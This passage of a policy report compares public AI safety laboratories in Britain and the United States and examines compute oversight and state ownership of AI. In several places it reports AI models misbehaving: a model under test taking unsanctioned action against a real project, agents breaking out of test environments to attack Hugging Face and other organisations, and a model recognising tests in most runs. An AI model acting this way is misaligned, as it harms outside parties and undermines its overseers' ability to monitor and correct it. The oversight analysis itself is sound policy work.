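| Yucca Mountain | 41–47% (1987) | 18–26% (2010) | No | No | Nevada refused |
| Onkalo | No comparable figure | 47% (OECD scale, 2023) | Yes, but not open | Yes | Host agreed in advance |

Trust seems to have mattered least for getting things built. Warp Speed succeeded with lower trust than the Super Collider had when Congress approved it. The successful programmes had a goal that leaders badly wanted to reach and enough money to hire people who could reach it.

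Funding depended on a narrower kind of trust than national polls measure. Members of Congress lost confidence in the collider's cost estimates but narrowly kept funding the space station. A record of missed promises would similarly endanger an AI laboratory more than a fall in average national trust would.

General trust most clearly affected acceptance, because acceptance required many people to cooperate. Vaccination needed most adults to act. Burying waste needed the agreement of communities that would live with it for thousands of years, and an outside authority could not easily force them to agree. Most findings of a model-testing laboratory would not need this kind of cooperation, but nationalised development might, because people would have to live near its data centres and power stations.

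### What hindsight can prove

These programmes are all famous, partly because of how they ended, and it is easy to find a cause that fits a known ending. If Congress had saved the collider in 1993, writers might now praise the bidding war for giving so many states an interest in it.

The verdicts also depend on the date of the assessment. A researcher choosing cases at the end of 2002 would have counted Yucca Mountain as a success, because Congress had just overridden Nevada and approved the site. Onkalo was then still a plan, and tunnelling had not begun. Its success is still provisional, because it has not buried any fuel and is due to operate until the 2120s.

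Warp Speed shows that a democracy with very low trust can deliver a large, urgent technical programme, and Apollo shows that such a programme does not need steady majority support. Neither case shows how much low trust raises the risk of failure. If a programme had a 60% chance of success in a trusting country and a 40% chance in a distrustful one, five cases would probably not reveal the difference.

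Estimating the effect of trust on whether programmes last would require a list of every large programme that Congress has approved since 1958, including the forgotten ones, with the level of public trust each year and the date when each programme was completed or cancelled. Even then, party polarisation grew as trust fell, so the two effects would be hard to separate. Comparing the votes on the collider and the space station avoids that problem because they took place in the same week, but for the same reason the comparison cannot measure the effect of a change in trust.

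Warp Speed is also a special case because it responded to an emergency that was killing thousands of people a week. Congress funded it quickly, and nobody had to persuade voters that the danger was real. A laboratory trying to prevent a first AI disaster has no such advantage, although AISI received an extra £120 million after security incidents, which suggests that smaller incidents can also prompt funding.

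## Public AI safety laboratories in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States both announced public AI safety laboratories in November 2023. Three years later, Britain's laboratory, AISI, was growing and publishing its results, while its American counterpart had no permanent director and had stopped releasing reports. Few people in either country trust their government, so comparing the laboratories helps show how much low trust matters.

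### How a laboratory tests a model

A laboratory first needs access to a model, preferably before release, while the company can still fix whatever the testers find. Car safety regulators can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it, but an unreleased AI model is not for sale, so the laboratory has to ask the company for it. The laboratory may also need more freedom than customers get. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* on a July 2026 test explains that the institute, as a trusted testing partner, can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. This lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who had found a way round the filters.

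The laboratory then gives the model tasks to perform. In April 2024, according to *Our fourth progress report*, the AI Security Institute ran tests on hacking, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and how far models could act on their own. In some hacking tests, a model works alone through many steps to attack a simulated computer network.

It is hard to find out how a model behaves when nobody is checking. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that when AISI evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Good behaviour in those runs is therefore weak evidence that the model will behave well in ordinary use.

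Finally, the laboratory reports its results to the company, which can change the model, and to ministers, who can decide whether to act. It may also publish them. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, described its first Frontier AI Trends Report as the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Some findings have to stay secret, since a full account of how a model helped plan a biological attack would help attackers.

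*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, gives reasons for a government to do this work itself. Companies study the safety of their own models, but to no common standard. Tests that bear on national security need very sensitive knowledge, which only governments have. Ministers who do not understand the technology will also regulate it badly. A university could help set standards and inform ministers, but it could hardly run the national security tests.

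In both countries, nearly all of this testing depends on the company's consent. A company can refuse, hand over the model too late for serious testing, or ignore the results. The government controls what it publishes, but its laboratory has a reason to be tactful because it will soon need access to the company's next model.

### AISI under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded Britain's AI Safety Institute. According to Eastern Eye, critics expected it to slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election in July 2024, and on 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told Parliament in a letter about the renamed institute that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, although the new name sounded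 like a shift in focus from losing control of AI to terrorists and hackers.

By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table.

The AI Security Institute had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and kept growing. In October 2026, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that it had more than a hundred technical experts. The institute says it set itself up "like a startup in the government", and it recruited a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director.

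The government's multi-year 2025 Spending Review pledged £240 million for AISI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Spread over four years, that would be £60 million a year. The Associated Press reported that the American laboratory's $10 million a year was about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which also implies roughly £60 million a year for AISI.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), dated 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new AI systems and develop technical standards. The Treasury did not say over what period the money would be spent, but spread over four years it would raise AISI's yearly budget by half. Hürriyet Daily News converts the sum to $161 million, which equals 16 years of the American laboratory's funding.

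AISI has kept its funding, staff and freedom to publish since the government that created it left office. In October 2026 Narayan compared the institute's purpose with that of the factory inspectorate, which Parliament created in 1833 because earlier laws on child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports the case for expertise inside the state, but the factory inspectors could enter a mill uninvited, whereas AISI has never had legal powers.

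### The model AISI did not get

In early September 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos 5.1, to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI.

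A likely reason emerged two weeks later. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied "because they’re American companies".

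On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Distrust of AISI does not seem to have stopped AI companies from working with it. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes a government spokesperson saying that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to international partners. A foreign government caused the interruption, so British voters' trust in their own government could hardly have prevented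 it.

A law might not have prevented it either. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Parliament could ban companies from selling untested models in Britain, but it would struggle to make an American company hand over a model that the White House wanted to see first, especially one not yet on sale in Britain.

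### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 AISI's director and research director, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister in a four-page letter that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI model consistently does what its developers intend (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI on the "significant limitations" of today's methods.

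De Zoete and Burnikell's main concern was that AI systems are taking over more of the work of building AI, which could speed up progress while making it harder for people to monitor. They believed that AI could advance beyond human control on the current course, but described themselves as "highly uncertain", a phrase Faisal quotes.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, and the prime minister's office put the AI Security Institute's letter (2026) on the government website the next day. That afternoon Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what the government promised:

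- Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.
- Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would rest on human control of AI, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and the use of AI for good.
- AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026.
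- AISI will offer its expertise to other countries.

Burnham also spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of their research, and planned to call the head of OpenAI.

The letter therefore changed the government's agenda within a day, but not AISI's powers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, but announced no power to make a company hand one over. The warning came just after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham thought AI tools had probably enabled. As with the security incidents before the October funding, it is hard to tell how much of the government's response was due to the institute's advice and how much to the news.

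### How the American laboratory fell silent

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models and follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency. The institute's name lost the word "safety" in June 2025 and changed again in 2026, to CAISSI.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the government hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

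Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the laboratory. Their account is therefore less certain than the vacant post or the missing reports, which anyone can check.

CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. It makes sense to keep some of the contents secret, such as the exact hacking tasks testers use, because anyone who knew them could train a model to pass them. But that reason does not apply to the rules on which models need testing, who tests them and what happens after a failure. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot tell how strict the framework is.

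The voluntary pact followed later that month, with Trump asking companies to do "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they were doing it. ABC News reports that the White House answered in general terms, pointing to a new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that Trump had ordered from his science advisers.

Washington is still interested in testing. When it asked for models to be kept from AISI, it assumed that American officials would test them first, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to American reviews before release. The American government may well know a good deal about these models, but it tells the public very little.

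### Whether White House attention could help

Some people argue, according to the Associated Press, that reporting to the White House could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money by moving AI safety officials closer to the president. The argument is worth considering, because a $10 million unit within a standards agency in the Commerce Department is easy to ignore.

British experience offers some support for the idea that a public laboratory benefits from being close to the head of government. AISI is close to the prime minister. Leung advises Burnham directly, the AI minister attends cabinet, and the directors' letter went straight to Downing Street. During the same months, the institute received more money and attention. NASA gained in a similar way from President Kennedy's backing.

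Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, but the published facts do not show that it has. CAISI's reports had stopped by August, and in November the former officials described the White House arrangement as recent, so the arrangement is probably not why the reports stopped.

The informality is itself a problem because an informal conversation leaves no signed, dated record. AISI's directors warned the prime minister in a signed, dated letter, so anyone can now compare their words with Burnham's. But if a CAISI finding changed after a call from the White House, Congress might never learn of it.

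Closeness to the White House could also lose CAISSI the trust of half the country. A laboratory known as a technical agency might get similar ratings from both parties' supporters, as the Food and Drug Administration does, but one seen as an arm of the White House would probably gain and lose supporters with every change of president.

### Why the two countries diverged

Britain is a low-trust democracy on the OECD's scale, and the United States is probably one too, but their public AI safety laboratories have fared very differently.

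| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $80 million, before the October 2026 increase | $10 million |
| Budget per resident | About $1.15 | About 3 cents |
| Leadership, November 2026 | Director in post | Acting director who also runs NIST |
| Public reports | Continuing | Stopped by August 2026 |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

Legal status does not explain why only one of the two laboratories has suffered. Neither was created by its own act of legislation, so ministers in Britain and a cabinet secretary in the United States could rename them without a vote. A hostile British government could cut AISI's funding as easily as a hostile American one could cut CAISI's. Statutory independence might protect both.

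Agreement between the parties explains more. A Conservative government founded AISI, and Labour governments have funded it generously. In September 2026, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked in Parliament about the model that AISI had not received. AJ Bell reports that Burnham invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion. British politicians argue about whether the institute has enough access, but the main parties seem to accept that it should exist.

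Polarisation does not explain CAISI's decline in the United States well. A Republican administration inherited the laboratory from a Democratic one in January 2025, and its director was dismissed more than a year later. If the Republicans had wanted to be rid of a rival's project, they would probably have closed it at the start. By August 2026 Congress was asking for the laboratory's reports. Polarisation may have made it easier to neglect, but something else must have happened in 2026.

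The laboratories' formal positions in government are also too similar to matter much. Both are units within larger bodies, under ministers or presidential appointees. An AI minister speaks for AISI in cabinet, but Burnham created that seat only in 2026, after the institute had been growing for nearly three years.

Leaders' attitudes fit the facts best. Burnham wants AI safety at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and benefits from an institute that can supply evidence. Trump prefers companies to police themselves, and he wants Washington to control any state testing and not publicise it. This explains why CAISSI could lose its public role while American testing continued. Inferring these attitudes only from how the leaders treat their laboratories would be circular, but both also stated their preferences in public speeches about subjects other than AISI and CAISSI.

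The location of the AI industry, rather than leaders' personal preferences, might explain why three British prime ministers in a row supported AISI. The most capable models come from American companies, including Google, which owns the London-based Google DeepMind. When the British government publishes an unwelcome finding, it mostly embarrasses another country's companies. It also gains influence that Britain, which the Associated Press described as "far less celebrated for its frontier technologies", would otherwise lack. American presidents already have influence over these companies and have more to lose from a damaging finding.

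The only public lobbying in the record is evidence against the explanation that industry lobbied CAISI into silence. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the laboratory more money and support, which is odd behaviour for a company trying to avoid scrutiny. The request doesn't prove good faith, because OpenAI may prefer a friendly federal tester to stricter rules from elsewhere. Other companies may have lobbied in private.

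Britain has sustained a public laboratory despite low trust, so low trust is not enough by itself to make one fail. Neither government cited public distrust as a reason for its decisions. Distrust of the bureaucracy may still have helped elect an American administration with little reason to strengthen CAISI, but an administration elected for other reasons might also have chosen to let companies police themselves. With only two countries to compare, low trust may also have made Britain's laboratory harder to sustain, and the laboratory might have failed under less committed ministers.

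### Whether AISI deserves belief

Money and political support do not guarantee that a laboratory's findings are correct or candid. The most obvious reason to doubt AISI's findings is its dependence on companies, which extends beyond access to models. In the October 2026 package that raised AISI's funding, the Treasury also announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. AISI does not receive those credits, but the government is accepting large gifts from companies whose products AISI inspects, and ministers might prefer AISI not to offend those companies.

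Some of AISI's evidence also comes from the companies. According to Faisal, the directors' letter drew on a report from Anthropic that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also drew on OpenAI's estimate that its AI agents' usage in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding pay in shares. Only the companies can measure such things at present. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and dramatic figures about its AI could attract investors as well as alarm ministers. The figures may be accurate, but the public would have more reason to believe them if AISI had been able to check them.

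How AISI handles bad news about itself is also a test of its credibility. In July 2026 an AI model that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against a real software project. The institute published an account that named the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one from OpenAI, and reported no evidence of real-world harm. It also admitted that it had been slow to reconsider its precautions as models improved and had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran.

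The AI Security Institute (AISI) did not disclose the incident entirely by choice, because the model had interacted with people outside the institute and the story might have come out anyway. Still, AISI wrote the account of its own failure and planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though the two were still settling the scope when the account appeared. In October, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) examined why the model had misbehaved and described improved security for tests. The incident also undermined the reassurance given by AISI's first Trends Report, which had found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests, and a body more concerned with its reputation might have played that down.

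AISI could have lost its access to companies' models by publishing its findings. Anthropic left it out of the Mythos 5.1 tests about six weeks after the July incident, but the White House's request explains this better than retaliation does, particularly because OpenAI, whose model also appeared in AISI's account, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Companies have so far tolerated AISI's public reports of their models' misbehaviour. Ministers have had less to tolerate, because the published findings have embarrassed the companies and the institute itself more than the government that funds it.

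## Government oversight of computing power

AISI can test a model only if its developer agrees. A government that oversees computing power depends less on developers' consent. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and officials can regulate the sale, location and use of chips as they do with other physical goods.

### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them, and a better training method can spread through a single research paper. Advanced chips are much scarcer. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that can influence those three firms can influence most of the supply.

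Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. It also estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Inspectors who visited only those five would probably miss most of the world's AI computing power.

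A chip count also shows how much computing someone could do but not what they are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

### Five tools

The mildest tool is a duty to report large training runs. Laws usually define "large" by the number of operations, or single steps of arithmetic. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra safety duties, though it may argue that its model is an exception. Such rules depend on companies complying, officials trusting the figures companies report, and companies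 trusting officials to keep their secrets.

Customer checks cover developers who rent chips instead of owning them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. Customers would have to trust the companies with details of their work, and officials would have to trust the companies to report even profitable clients.

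Export controls, such as American licence requirements for chip sales to China, bind the seller but are harder to enforce against the buyer. A distributor in a third country can sign a form promising not to resell the chips, and the exporting country's government has to decide whether to believe the promise.

Location tracking would let officials check where chips are. A server at a known location can send a signal to a chip, and because nothing travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner has to leave the feature switched on and trust that it does nothing else.

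Licensing is the strictest tool, because a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model. Developers would have to comply before any harm had occurred, and the public would have to believe that officials could judge the risk. California has moved some way towards licensing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for state-written safety standards, independent tests throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

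### Working out the size of a training run

Officials can estimate the number of operations in a training run from how many chips the developer used, how fast the chips are, what share of that speed they achieved, and how long they ran. A reasonable example for the number of chips is 25,000 H100s, since a commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guessed that Anthropic used about that much computing power to train one of its Opus models.

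1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with the 16-bit numbers often used in training, so 25,000 of them could perform 2.5 × 10¹⁹.
2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their top speed, the cluster performs 10¹⁹ operations a second.
3. A run of 90 days lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is 7.8 × 10²⁵.

That total is nearly eight times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and about a fifth below the old American threshold of 10²⁶. The cluster would pass the first after 12 days and the second after 116. The table shows how the total depends on the assumptions.

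| Training run | Operations | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 chips, 40% of top speed, 90 days | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same at 60% of top speed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| The same at 40%, with 8-bit numbers | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| The same as the first row, for 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| The same as the first row, with 2,500 chips | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

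An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could easily misjudge whether it exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The 8-bit row is especially awkward because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on these less precise numbers, so the total doubles although the cluster does no more work. Officials can detect a large run from outside, but they need the company's own records to classify one near a threshold.

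### Frontier models that stay under the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also includes data on the company's progress that AI developers rarely share. Because the disclosure covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest may have used more, as a forum commenter pointed out. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure earlier, when it said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model but that it expected later ones to be much bigger (Willison, 2025).

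The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a stronger claim by Kaplan: a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, because of better methods. The forum commenter guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive, so a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now need 10²⁶.

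California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which companies they cover. This is a serious problem because a law could cover a company for training one large model but miss a rival with an equally capable smaller one.

Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models. Kaplan's disclosure, four days after Sacks spoke, weakens that argument, since a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations is only eight times above the proposed threshold. Sacks has a stronger case when he predicts that a fixed threshold will cover more and more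 companies as computing gets cheaper. A fixed threshold can therefore burden small developers while missing efficient ones.

Chips are still important. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that limits on hardware would hardly slow improvements that work on any amount of it, but could hold back those that help only at scale, which often bring the largest advances. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use it for experiments and for generating training data as well as for the final training run. A company's total computing power may therefore be a better trigger for oversight than the size of its largest training run.

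OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan thinks loss is useful for forecasting but would make a poor limit. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on a general index of capability, against 149 for o3, so a cap on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. A developer could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. Nobody can estimate loss by counting chips, so even a suspicious regulator would have to take the figure from the company.

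### What Europe and America enforce

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations, which could open in December or slip to January, concern AI agents that got out of test environments in summer 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

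The case may depend on an exemption for research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during testing. The dispute matters beyond this case because companies' strongest models may be unreleased. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the capability index, against 179.4 for the best Claude model on sale. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have no powers during testing, when some of the worst accidents could happen.

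The United States has no federal equivalent. It relies mainly on export controls, and officials have long wanted a way to see where chips end up. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the idea that July.

The need for oversight became plainer on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that Huang had never acknowledged this before. He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Lawmakers also worry that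 Chinese companies evade the rules by buying through intermediaries in Southeast Asia, or by renting computing power remotely, which requires no smuggling.

Senators of both parties doubted Huang, and some of their doubt extends to the officials in charge. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers the controls, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. This distrust seems more likely to tighten enforcement than to end it.

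### Europeans trust Brussels more than their own governments

In the spring 2025 Eurobarometer, a survey run for the European Commission, 52% of respondents across the EU said they tended to trust the EU, the highest share since 2007. A little over a third said they tended to trust their national government. Both figures come from the same people answering the same kind of question, so they are easier to compare than the American 17% and the OECD's 40%.

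The EU's lead may be partly due to people blaming national ministers, rather than Brussels, for hospital queues and taxes. A 2011 study by Muñoz, Torcal and Bonet found that people who trusted their national institutions were also more likely to trust the European Parliament, but that trust in the Parliament was lower in countries where national institutions were widely trusted. If the same holds for AI, an EU regulator could be most welcome in the countries whose own governments would find it hardest to regulate AI.

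The Commission has not yet had to rely on public goodwill, because questioning two American companies about their security requires nothing of European citizens. Ordering a popular AI model off the market would affect citizens directly, and those who disliked the decision might well stop trusting the Commission.

### Whose distrust matters

Customer checks would affect few ordinary citizens, because the thresholds are far above anything most of them do. In the worked example, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million hours of chip time, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. But a developer could evade the checks by splitting a run among several cloud companies under different names, and officials would need records of much smaller customers to catch this. A government could also use those records against people it disliked, so the fear of surveillance is reasonable where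 the law does not limit who can see the records.

Firms have more immediate reasons to resist oversight. Competitors can infer how efficient a company's methods are from the size of its training runs, and a leak from a ministry would be hard to undo. Some companies now disclose more than the law requires, but they choose which information to volunteer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power.

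Distrust among companies also affects legislation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks calling a draft bill in Congress with the 10²⁵ threshold "Anthropic-written" and warning that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Anthropic may be sincere about safety, but a rule that costs a start-up more than it costs Anthropic will look self-serving. Legislators who rely on the company's expertise come under the same suspicion.

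Chip tracking is the most sensitive oversight tool internationally. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in chips sold there, and Nvidia denied that any existed. A location feature built to help American enforcement would make such denials harder to believe and give foreign buyers another reason to prefer non-American suppliers.

Kaplan's disclosure also makes agreements between rival states harder to design. Some proposals for slowing AI development assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN fears that small, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train one, and another commenter in the thread concludes that a pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped. The 25,000 chips in the worked example are about one in 800 of the world's total. The commenter who supplied that number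 is less pessimistic, because the most dangerous abilities may still need larger training runs.

Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition to data centres, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Residents complain mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, and often about officials who negotiated with developers in private. Their opposition does little to obstruct the oversight of existing chips, but it is more of a problem for governments that want to build their own computing centres. It could also push private centres into countries with weaker rules.

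### Verification in place of trust

Supporters of compute oversight can reply that it is meant to make trust less necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union hardly trusted each other, yet under a treaty signed in 1987 each let the other's inspectors watch it destroy missiles. California's lawmakers have adopted the principle of "trust, but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and lets government bodies check what the companies report. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

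Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, apply the idea to everything a company computes. Each company would log every job on its chips, label each job's purpose and publish the totals. In their illustration, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its computing power used for research on new capabilities from 66% to 20%. They concede the basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

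That would be accurate enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but not to rule out a secret training run, so an auditor could unknowingly approve a dishonest company's accounts. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI uses the equivalent of at least 2 million H100s, and 6% of that is 120,000, nearly five times the cluster in the worked example.

California may soon put this sort of accounting into law. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by the state's attorney general and a state senator, that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving developers could spend on recursive self-improvement. Independent checkers would verify monthly safety reports, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. Because a computing job's legality could depend on whether it is labelled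 as self-improvement, companies would have a strong reason to dispute the labels.

Verification also shifts the need for trust to the verifier. METR, the nonprofit that AISI chose to review its July incident, spent part of the autumn at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that competitors would not see it. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which is more than outsiders are usually told, but readers still have to take its word for what that evidence showed. This may be an improvement in a low-trust democracy if people distrust a technical nonprofit less than they distrust ministers or AI companies, but nobody has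 yet tested whether they do.

Inspectors also cannot audit chips they do not know about. A country that had smuggled in 25,000 H100s could open every declared data centre to inspection and still pass. A verification scheme therefore depends as much on customs enforcement and export licensing as on audits, and Huang's testimony suggests that some chips are getting past these controls.

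## State ownership and direction of AI development

A company that passes every inspection still decides what to build and when to release it. A government that wanted to make those decisions itself would have to direct AI development or own some of it. Proposals range from giving scientists time on public supercomputers to confiscating OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the proposals are American, as are most of the leading companies.

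### From shared computers to confiscation

In the mildest version, the state owns computers and lets researchers use them, while private companies carry on as before. The largest current example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order (White House, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025) requires the Energy Department to link its supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform that can train scientific models and run automated experiments. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. Companies can take part through partnership agreements, and the government gets no share in the companies. In August, NIST (2026) announced that it was joining through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, which are separate from CAISSI. The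 mission is running, but its budget is in dispute.

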